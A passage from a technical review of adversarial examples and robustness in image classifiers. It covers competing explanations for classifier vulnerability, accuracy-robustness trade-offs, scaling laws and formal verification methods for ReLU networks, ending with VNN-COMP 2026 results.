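Gilmer and Hendrycks argued that the debate was too narrow. They saw non-robust features as one instance of a familiar problem, in which models rely on superficial correlations and fail when the data change. They pointed to networks that reach 50% accuracy on ImageNet using only fine detail that looks plain grey to a person. On this view the weakness again lies in correlations in the data, but protecting a model against one kind of change can make it more sensitive to another. For example, adversarial training had reduced accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. The medical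 experiments of Mouton and colleagues mostly showed the opposite, so the effect seems to depend on the type of corruption and the data. Engstrom and colleagues agreed with Gilmer and Hendrycks that small perturbations are only a fraction of the changes that matter.

### Features that are useful only to some learners

The relabelling experiments used supervised learning, which learns from labelled examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* describes a test with three other methods that use no labels: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden parts of a picture, and removing added noise. The researchers trained networks by all four methods on data containing only robust or only non-robust features. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with the original pictures.

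On CIFAR-10, the worst result across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. In the supervised experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, the two kinds had scored almost the same. The researchers who tested the four methods concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, much like a backdoor (a meaningless mark planted in training pictures so that a network will associate it with a label).

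The comparison with backdoors is overstated, because non-robust features predict the labels of real test pictures, while a planted mark predicts nothing in untouched ones. Training without labels does little to make a network retain a faint pattern, even one that predicts the labels well. Still, the result suggests that vulnerability depends partly on training, because the learning method affects which of the available patterns a network learns.

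The same study weakens the argument from the robust dataset. Under AutoAttack, an ordinary supervised network trained on such data kept only about 12% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Changing only the training data gives some robustness to small perturbations, but almost none at the radius researchers use most often.

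### Measuring the share of bugs

Both kinds of attack exist, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026) proposes a way to count those that do not alter any predictive pattern, which it calls "adversarial bugs". The researchers trained four more networks of the same design as the attacked one, from different random starting weights, and averaged their outputs. They measured how far this average moved between the original and the attacked picture, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two lists of probabilities. They then divided this distance by the typical distance between ordinary pictures of the original and new categories. A score near 0 indicates a bug, while a score near 1 means that the attack changed the other networks' outputs as much as replacing the picture with a real one from the new category would.

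On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.10 when each value could change by at most one grey level. That share fell to 39.6% at three grey levels, 14.5% at five and 0.2% at eight. So at the usual radius of 8/255, nearly all successful attacks on ordinary networks alter patterns that other networks have also learned. For an adversarially trained network, the share was 36.6% at eight grey levels and 3.5% at 32.

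Random changes to an image also disrupt bugs more easily than ordinary attacks. When the researchers randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the attacked pictures, ordinary attacks still produced the target category 95.1% of the time. Attacks built not to transfer did so 3.9% of the time, and the network returned to the correct answer in 85.7% of cases.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights shift slightly, removes many of the bugs. Under attacks of one grey level, it reduced the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average ℓ2 change needed to alter the non-robust features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training, and accuracy under attacks of eight grey levels was 0.6%.

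These proportions depend on the assumption that separately trained networks learn the same patterns. If the attacked network had learned a real pattern that the other four missed, an attack on that pattern would count as a bug. The 0.10 cut-off is also a choice, and the researchers expect a continuum rather than two distinct groups.

### Superposition

Another explanation concerns how a network stores features, wherever they come from. Each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, and a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. A layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 mutually perpendicular directions. It can hold more features if their directions overlap a little, which researchers call superposition. Suppose feature i is present with strength aᵢ and has direction vᵢ, of length 1. Reading off feature j then gives

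aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. This sum is interference, and it is usually small because few features are present at once. Suppose that one feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, and that a typical input contains three of those at full strength. They add 0.3 to the reading. An attacker who can raise every feature by 0.05 adds only 0.05 to the reading directly, but another 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 through the overlaps.

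Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that the vulnerability of small artificial networks closely followed the number of features per dimension. They were hesitant to say how much of the problem this explains in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025) went further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggesting that superposition may be the main cause. They showed that adversarial training reduces superposition in networks that represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. In one comparison, the average interference in a robust network was about half that in an ordinary one.

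Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that tries to separate activations into features. It reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately, as expected if fewer features overlapped. Projected gradient descent also raised the average number of active features in the last stage of a network from 126 to 351. Both findings fit the account, but they are indirect, because the researchers had no way to change the superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changed.

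Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran more specific tests in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained small linear networks with fewer internal dimensions than classes to pick the class with the most evidence in the input. In such a network, the overlaps between features determine the best attack, and projected gradient descent found attacks in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

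Unlike the others, this account predicts that two networks can use exactly the same features and still not share adversarial examples, if they store those features differently. When the inputs were independent of one another, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and attacks transferred between them 5% of the time. When strong correlations in the inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, attacks transferred 98% of the time.

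The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues placed a narrow layer before the final step of a network and tested whether overlaps between categories predicted an attack's side effects on categories other than the true one and the target. When this layer had two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten categories, the correlation was 0.89, but the network classified only 58.7% of unchanged pictures correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Overlap in the last layer explains little in less compressed networks, although interference in earlier layers may matter more.

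They describe superposition as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. The artificial distribution of Tsipras and colleagues supports this, because a linear classifier with a single output fails under attack there even though it does not need to pack features together. If superposition is the cause, vulnerability is a property of the model, and a wide enough network could avoid it. Such a network would need many more neurons, because superposition lets a network of limited size represent so many features.

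The feature account and the superposition account may also describe different parts of one process. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 faint ones, each a thirtieth as strong. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels. On this account, robust training reduces superposition because it leaves fewer features to store. However, the clear split depends heavily on the experiment's design. The attack's size was a tenth of the average input's length, roughly five times a faint feature's entire signal or more, so the network could gain little by keeping those features.

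### Geometry in many dimensions

Some researchers have argued that adversarial examples follow from the number of input values alone. Suppose inputs follow a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, where two typical points are about 78 apart. If a classifier assigns just 1% of inputs to some category, then at least 99.6% of all inputs lie within distance 5 of one in that category. Shafahi and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, used an argument of this kind to show that every classifier is vulnerable if each class is spread widely enough. The vulnerability would then come from the data, and engineering could not remove it.

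Real images do not meet this condition. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), each class occupies too small a region for the theorems to apply. Attacks still needed less change per pixel at higher resolution. On one dataset, the mean squared change fell about fifteenfold as the image size rose from 64 to 400. If those sizes are pixels per side, the larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so the total ℓ2 length of the attack grew by about 60%. These results fit a geometric explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that small changes to many values add up.

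A newer version places the problem in the network. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a category with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas real pictures of one category varied in about 10 to 20. A set this large comes close to almost every possible input. If this explanation is right, networks with lower-dimensional sets should be more robust, and the researchers found this pattern across 18 networks.

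The correlation does not establish the direction of causation, since adversarial training could shrink the sets as a side effect. The simplified model also gives distances that are too large. It puts a random input about 7 away from a full-dimensional set (a squared distance of about 50), while an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows a change of length 1.7 at most.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed the "dimpled manifold" model, which also locates the problem in the network. In this model, natural pictures lie close to a thin surface in the space of possible inputs. Training first brings the decision boundary close to this surface, then makes shallow dents in the boundary so that each training picture falls on the correct side. An attack can therefore cross the boundary with a short step off the surface. If the model is right, attacks confined to natural-looking pictures must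 be much larger than attacks that can leave the surface. The relabelling experiments seem at first to count against the model, because steps away from natural pictures should teach a new network little about those pictures.

### What gradient descent selects

Several theorems describe data for which a robust network exists but ordinary training produces a fragile one. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved one such theorem for two-layer networks in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, but only for attacks on the training examples. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) extended it to new examples in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. They assume that the data form well-separated clusters, each with one of two labels, and allow the network far more weights than it needs. Training still produces a network that classifies new examples accurately but can be fooled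 by small changes to them.

A linear simplification shows how this can happen. Take 25 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, with centres at right angles to one another and each at distance 100 from the origin. A classifier that assigns each input to the nearest centre can withstand a change of about 71. Suppose training instead produces weights that are the sum of all the centres, each with a plus or minus sign according to its label. This classifies every centre correctly, but an attacker can now move against all 25 centres at once and reach the boundary with a change of only 20. In general, the distance to the boundary is √(d/k) for d dimensions and k clusters, so it shrinks as the number of clusters grows. The same perturbation works on every example with the same label and carries over to other networks trained on such data, as Frei and colleagues also proved for their networks.

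*Feature Averaging* (2024) names this tendency and describes a possible remedy. With two broad labels, gradient descent merges the patterns of different clusters, but when each cluster has its own label, the network learns the patterns separately and is more robust. The researchers saw a similar difference in how features were arranged in networks trained on CIFAR-10 with two labels and with ten. None of the other accounts predicts that finer labels on the same pictures should help. A fragile network could fit the finer labels equally well, so the benefit depends on which solution gradient descent finds. If this account holds for deep networks, which the theorems do not cover, changing the training could remove much of the vulnerability without changing the data.

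### Small effects on people

People recognise everyday pictures accurately and are mostly unaffected by perturbations that fool networks, which is good evidence that vulnerability on this scale is not inevitable. But people are not completely immune. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) computed perturbations that fooled many networks at once, then showed people the altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second. People's choices shifted slightly towards the attacker's category. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) gave people time to look, asked them which of two altered pictures looked more like, say, a cat, and still found a small shift.

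A flaw specific to one network's weights should not affect people this way. The shift therefore suggests that some perturbations contain patterns that human vision also responds to, which is consistent with the feature account. Attacks designed to fool many networks are the most likely to contain shared patterns, so the result may not extend to ordinary attacks on a single network. The effect was also small, so people evidently recognise objects without relying much on these patterns. It is unclear how much accuracy a network would lose if it did the same.

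## What robustness costs in accuracy, data and compute

Networks that withstand attacks still make more mistakes on ordinary pictures than networks trained only for accuracy. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's 186 adversarially trained models, the newest from 2024, with the best ordinary classifiers. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) used vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of small patches. These networks nearly matched the leaderboard's best robust accuracy and had better accuracy on ordinary pictures.

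| Test set and radius | Most robust RobustBench model: clean / robust | Wu and colleagues: clean / robust | Best ordinary model: clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% / 75.28% | 95.76% / 74.97% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% / 87.28% | 97.00% / 86.06% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% / 44.78% | 82.45% / 44.07% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% / 62.12% | – | 91.0% |

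The robust accuracy figures are upper bounds. The corresponding figure for ordinary networks is close to zero. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of nearly all of these networks to below 10%.

Part of the gap in clean accuracy comes from comparing different architectures. When Bunzel compared robust models only with published scores for exactly the same architecture, the average loss was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) gives a more direct comparison, because the same researchers trained the same ImageNet networks with both standard and robust training. The robust versions were about 10 points less accurate on clean images.

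### Does an accurate and robust classifier exist?

Tsipras and colleagues proved that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable for their artificial distribution, in which the two classes overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that classes of real images do not overlap in this way. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances in grey levels.

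| Dataset | Usual radius | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 26 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

These figures leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures.

If the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can label every picture correctly and withstand any change of up to r by choosing the class whose nearest member is closest to the input. An attacked picture is at most r from its own class and at least 2r − r = r from every other class. On CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between classes is 27 grey levels, more than three times the usual attack radius.

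However, the proof depends on the distance between all pictures that could occur, and the measurements cover only those in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but it weakens their argument considerably, because the artificial distribution would pass the same test. If we draw 60,000 inputs from the version with 10,000 weak values, every two inputs from opposite classes will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one value, while the attacker needs a change of only 0.06. Yet no classifier for that distribution can exceed 95% accuracy both with and without an attack. Wide spacing within a dataset therefore can't rule out a trade-off.

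Prach and Lampert argue in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) that human vision is better evidence that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Training may not find one, however. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues withstood a ten-step attack on about 93% of its training pictures but only 43.5% of test pictures, so much of its robustness did not carry over to new pictures.

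Dropout, a standard remedy that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap. When added to one robust training method on SVHN, it raised accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4% and clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%. Because both figures rose, the network trained without dropout had not reached the limit of any unavoidable trade-off between them.

### Robust learning needs more examples

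In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that a training set can be large enough to train an accurate classifier but too small to train a robust one. They studied two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions centred at θ and −θ. A learner can estimate θ by multiplying each training example by its label and averaging the results, then use this estimate as the weights of a linear classifier.

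For example, suppose an input has 10,000 values, the entries of θ are all +1 or −1, and the noise in each value has standard deviation 6. A learner with one training example gets weights that are mostly noise, but on a new input the errors largely cancel and the classifier is right about 99.7% of the time. An attacker can exploit every weight at once, which lowers the total by ε‖w‖₁, as in any linear classifier. At ε = 0.5 this reduction is about 24,000, while the total averages 10,000, so robust accuracy is close to zero. Averaging ten examples reduces the noise in the weights enough to raise robust accuracy to about 86%, and averaging twenty raises it to more than 99%.

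The general result has θ of length √d, where d is the number of input values, and noise that grows in proportion to d^(1/4). One example is then enough for 99% clean accuracy, while 99% robust accuracy takes a number of examples proportional to

ε²√d

except at very small radii. This is nearly the best possible. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, no learning algorithm does appreciably better under attack than guessing, whatever kind of model it uses.

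How many extra training examples robustness requires depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose values are all +1 or −1, much like the black and white pixels of MNIST. Linear classifiers again needed many more examples to be robust, but rounding each value back to +1 or −1 before classifying removed the need for extra examples. This may help explain why robust training works so much better on MNIST than on photographs.

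In the worst case, the amount of data needed to learn a robust classifier grows exponentially with the number of input values. Prach and Lampert constructed data in which all but one of the values are random signs, and an arbitrary rule determines the label from these signs. The last value is tiny but has the same sign as the label. A classifier can easily learn to predict the label perfectly from this value alone, but a small perturbation can flip its sign. A classifier that applies the rule to the other values is both perfectly accurate and robust, but learning an arbitrary rule requires seeing most of the combinations of signs, and their number doubles with every added value.

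They found a milder version of this in CIFAR-10. They split the pictures into 3,072 directions, ordered by how much the pictures vary along each. The last 2,560 directions contain only about 2% of the variation, but an ordinary network given only those directions reached about 85% accuracy. With only the first 16, which contain 72% of the variation, accuracy was 43%. When the researchers kept the first 16 and the last 2,560 but removed those in between, ordinary training still reached 86%, while certified accuracy fell to 35%. Much of what makes CIFAR-10 easy for ordinary training is therefore too faint for a robust classifier to use.

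Each doubling of the training set reliably raised certified accuracy by about 5 points at a small ℓ2 radius, while more computation on the same data helped much less. At that rate, another 25 points would take 32 times as many images, though the gains would shrink as accuracy approached its ceiling.

### A lower limit on model size

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how many parameters (adjustable weights) a model needs if it is to fit its training data without changing steeply anywhere. Suppose that n training examples with d values each have partly random labels, and that a model with p parameters fits these labels more closely than it could by learning only their predictable part. Its Lipschitz constant must then be at least of order

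√(nd / p)

A model with about n parameters can fit the labels of n training examples, but its Lipschitz constant grows like √d, where d is the dimension of the input. Keeping the constant near 1 requires about nd parameters, d times as many.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. Under isoperimetry, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so its chance of matching random labels on n examples in d dimensions is at most about exp(−nd/L²). Ignoring logarithmic factors, a family of functions with p parameters behaves roughly like exp(p) separate functions, so it is unlikely to contain a good fit unless p is at least nd/L².

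ImageNet has about 1.4 × 10⁷ pictures with 2 × 10⁵ values each. Bubeck and Sellke assumed that the pictures vary in only about a hundredth as many dimensions, and estimated that a robust model would need at least 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. Robust ImageNet networks at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. Bubeck and Sellke called this reasoning highly speculative, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed dimension. They also cited a measured dimension of about 40 for ImageNet, which would require only about 6 × 10⁸ parameters, well within the range of existing networks.

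The law also leaves out the constant in front of the square root. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) gives a version in which this constant is roughly η/512, where η is how far the training error falls below the noise level. With η = 0.1, the minimum number of parameters the theorem guarantees is about 26 million times smaller than when the constant is left out, or at most a few thousand for ImageNet. The true constant may be much larger than the proven one. For now, the law gives good reason to expect robust models to be large, but the ImageNet figure is a guess.

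### How far scaling could go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness grows with resources. They adversarially trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial pictures, which they made with programs that imitate CIFAR-10. They then fitted several formulas to the results. One of them is

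loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training pictures, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. The other letters are fitted constants, and two of them, B and E, change with the quality of the artificial pictures.

A network whose size and amount of training data were chosen with these formulas reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The current RobustBench leader uses the same architecture with an extra step, described in *MeanSparse* (2024), that blocks small variations in the network's internal signals. It scores 1.6 points higher under attack, but this small improvement needs some caution because blocked signals also give an attack no gradient to follow.

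The formula above predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic pictures. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The best network in the study used somewhat more than 10²¹, so the estimate extrapolates across more than eight powers of ten. The plateau also depends on the choice of formula. For one set of artificial pictures, a formula without the term E predicted a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which is below the floor of 0.55 or 0.56 in the formulas that have one.

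The human comparison is independent evidence of a limit on accuracy under attack. Three members of the research team tried to identify the 2,629 attacked test pictures that had fooled the best network. On average they got about 64% right, about 25 percentage points lower than for the same pictures before the attack. If people identified all the other attacked pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

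The researchers judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had removed any clear sign of the original category or replaced it with another. For 39% of these, most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network. Without the invalid pictures, robust accuracy would be 79.49% for the network and 96.46% for humans. The study is small. Its attacks also targeted the network, so an attack designed for human vision might lower human accuracy further.

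These results also show a limitation of the distances that Yang and colleagues measured. The closest CIFAR-10 training pictures with different labels are 54 grey levels apart, yet a change of eight levels can turn a picture of a horse into something that people no longer call a horse. The distances don't account for the altered picture because it is not in the dataset. A benchmark that still counts "horse" as the correct answer marks a classifier wrong when it agrees with people. That part of the loss in accuracy comes from the choice of radius, and more data or computing power will not remove it.

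### Resources or principle

If the remaining loss of accuracy comes from limited resources, then larger networks, more data and longer training should raise clean and robust accuracy together. The gap between robust and ordinary networks should also close when both have the same resources. If the loss is unavoidable in principle, then past some point, improving one kind of accuracy should reduce the other, regardless of the resources used.

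There is good evidence that clean and robust accuracy can improve together. When Wu and colleagues replaced the original CIFAR-10 pictures with 50 million artificial ones, clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%, and accuracy under a 40-step attack rose from 56.9% to 73.6%. In a separate comparison, a larger network and five times as many training passes raised clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.76% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 74.97%. They also varied how much weight training gave to robustness, and doubling that weight from its best setting slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

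Whether the gap closes is less clear. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison is 0.17 points more accurate on clean pictures than its ordinary counterpart. But that counterpart is a smaller network of a related design, and many robust models train on extra data. A fairer test would train the same architecture with and without robust training on the same enlarged dataset, at several sizes, and leave out pictures that people no longer recognise after an attack. If the gap shrank steadily towards zero, that would be strong evidence that the lost accuracy comes from limited data and compute. If it levelled off while networks under attack still did well on their training pictures and poorly on new ones, the cause could still be too little data. If it remained once networks under attack did equally well on both, that would point to a real conflict between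 accuracy and robustness.

Even if more data and compute could remove the loss of accuracy, the amount needed may be impractical, as the estimate of 10³⁰ operations suggests. The estimate is based on current training methods, and better ones could lower it. Using the same amount of compute as the previous record holder, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network that was less than a third of the size and about one point more robust.

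## Proving that a trained network is robust

A verifier is a program that tries to produce a certificate by examining a network that is already trained. It treats the task as a search for the worst allowed input. If f_c is the network's score for the category it predicts and f_i its score for another category, the prediction is robust when

min over allowed x′ and all i ≠ c of [ f_c(x′) − f_i(x′) ] > 0

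Any allowed input that brings this lead down to zero or below is a counterexample, and finding one settles the question the other way.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, divide verifiers into two families. Complete verifiers always find a proof or a counterexample if they have enough time. Incomplete verifiers are much faster, but they only calculate a lower bound on the minimum. If the bound is positive, the prediction is robust, but if it is negative, the prediction may still be robust because the true minimum may be higher.

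### Why an exact answer can take so long

Most of this work concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Fixing the sign of every ReLU's input makes the whole network a linear function, and a standard solver can then find the minimum quickly. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs. For a network with 300 ReLUs, tiny by current standards, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

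*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check, but deciding whether one exists is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary logical formula can be made true. This is because a network can encode such a formula. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) computes their logical "or", since it is 1 when at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. For x between 0 and 1, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1, so requiring this output to be zero makes x behave like a true-or-false variable. These pieces can be combined into a network that has a counterexample exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every such formula quickly, which no known method can do.

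NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many networks are easier to verify. Katz and colleagues' program, also called Reluplex, keeps a tentative value for every neuron and lets some of these values temporarily break the ReLU rule. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) explains that the program then repairs the violations one at a time, and that splitting a ReLU produces two new problems, one for each sign of its input. Many ReLUs never needed to be split. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of 300-ReLU networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. These networks were about ten times larger than those earlier methods could handle.

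### A network small enough to verify by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. This is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the predicted category leads its only rival by

1.5 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

At most one of the two ReLUs can be positive, and their sum is the distance between x₁ and x₂, which is at most 1. The lead is never below 0.5, so the prediction is robust. The question is whether a program can prove this without testing infinitely many inputs.

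The method that needs the least computation is interval propagation, which gives every neuron a lowest and a highest possible value and carries these bounds through the network layer by layer. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1. The worst case is then 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, and the proof fails. It fails because intervals don't track how neurons vary together, so the calculation allows both ReLUs to reach 1 at once, which would require x₁ to be both larger and smaller than x₂.

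Linear bounds keep some of that information. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing both ReLUs with this line gives

1.5 − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 − (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 0.5

The inputs cancel, and the bound equals the true minimum. Splitting into cases also works, even with intervals. When x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the first outputs at most 1, so the lead is at least 0.5. The case x₁ < x₂ is symmetric.

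### Linear bounds in a deep network

In a larger network, a verifier first needs a range [l, u] for the input of each ReLU. If l is at least zero or u at most zero, the ReLU is linear over the whole range and needs no approximation. Otherwise, two lines enclose it:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Any slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line. CROWN, the method behind most current verifiers, works backwards from the output. To bound the output from below, it replaces each ReLU with a positive weight by its lower line and each one with a negative weight by its upper line. This bounds the output below by a linear function of the previous layer, and repeating the step for each earlier layer gives a linear function w·x + b of the input alone. The calculation is then the same as for a linear classifier, so over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀, the lead is at least w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖₁.

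The ranges [l, u] come from the same procedure, applied to each neuron in turn as if it were the output. Salman and colleagues point out that a practical network can require millions of these separate problems, so each has to be quick to solve. Looseness also builds up, because a wide range in an early layer produces loose lines, which widen the ranges in the next layer.

### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

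Researchers call such approximations relaxations, because they allow combinations of values that the real network can't produce. The tightest convex relaxation of one ReLU over its range is a triangle, bounded below by 0 and z and above by the line through the two endpoints. Salman and colleagues proved that no verifier in a large class of fast ones can do better than using the full triangle at every ReLU. The class includes interval propagation, CROWN and several methods that had looked quite different.

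A small change to the worked network shows what this costs. Let the lead be

1.25 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

If both ReLUs are positive, their sum is 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. The sum is also at most 1 in every other case, so the true minimum is 0.25. The two upper lines add up to x₁ + 0.5, which reaches 1.5, so the bound is −0.25. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, each ReLU outputs 0.5, but its upper line is at 0.75. Changing the lower slopes can't improve this bound, because it depends only on the upper lines, which are already as low as they can go.

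To measure the loss in real networks, Salman and colleagues computed the best possible bound of this kind exactly, which took more than 22 years of processor time. They used networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, some trained normally and some trained for robustness. The optimal relaxation certified radii only slightly larger than an existing fast method did, while the smallest successful attacks they found were consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified radius. Weak attacks may explain some of that gap, but much of it came from the relaxation, because it also fell well short of the exact answer where an exact solver could finish.

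Several methods get past the theorem's limit. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) does so while still treating one neuron at a time, by using the separate inputs to a ReLU, not just their weighted sum. In the modified example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂ and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is at most x₂. Their sum is therefore at most 1, which gives the true minimum of 0.25. Other methods bound several neurons jointly or divide the problem into cases.

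It isn't always possible to design the network so that the triangle is exact. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023), Baader, Müller and colleagues proved that for some functions of several inputs, including some that are convex and never decrease, no ReLU network that represents the function makes these single-neuron relaxations always exact. For interval bounds, the same is true of some functions of a single input. These results matter less than they may seem to, because a certificate needs only a positive bound, not an exact one, so a network with a comfortable lead can tolerate some looseness.

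### Splitting until the bounds are good enough

Branch and bound turns an incomplete verifier into a complete one. It computes a quick bound, and if the bound is negative, it splits the problem in two and tries again on each half. In the modified example, a split on the sign of x₁ − x₂ settles the half where x₁ is smaller, since the lead there is at least 1.25 − (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is never below 0.25. The other half still has a bound of −0.25. Splitting it again on the sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1 leaves two linear cases, both with a minimum of 0.25. The proof needs three cases instead of four. The saving can be much larger in a large network, because one positive bound can settle every combination of signs within its branch. A verifier can also split the range of an input instead of a ReLU, which works well when the network has few inputs.

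The verifier α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois, combines these ideas. The α stands for the slopes of the lower lines. Every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so the program can adjust them by gradient ascent to raise the bound, and the bound is still correct, though looser, if it stops early. The β is used for the splits. In the half where some neuron's input z is at least zero, subtracting βz from the lead never raises it, for any β ≥ 0. A lower bound on the result over all allowed inputs is therefore a lower bound on the lead in that half. For instance, x₁ − x₂ can be as low as −1 over the whole square, but with β = 1 the bound becomes 0, the correct minimum for the half where x₁ ≥ x₂. This lets the program use each split without a slow general-purpose solver, and process many cases at once on a graphics processor. The program also adds constraints that link several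 neurons, and uses an exact solver for some small networks.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers ran the tools on rented machines of equal cost, and most teams chose a machine with one graphics processor. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. Each instance is one question about one network and has its own time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and none for running out of time, and it lost 150 points for a wrong answer.

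α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025, and solved 3,164 instances (93.8%). Of these, 1,982 were proofs and 1,182 were counterexamples. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months by having Anthropic's Claude Code write the program, solved 3,108 without a wrong answer. PyRAT and NeuralSAT solved 79% and 78%. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on nine of the benchmarks.

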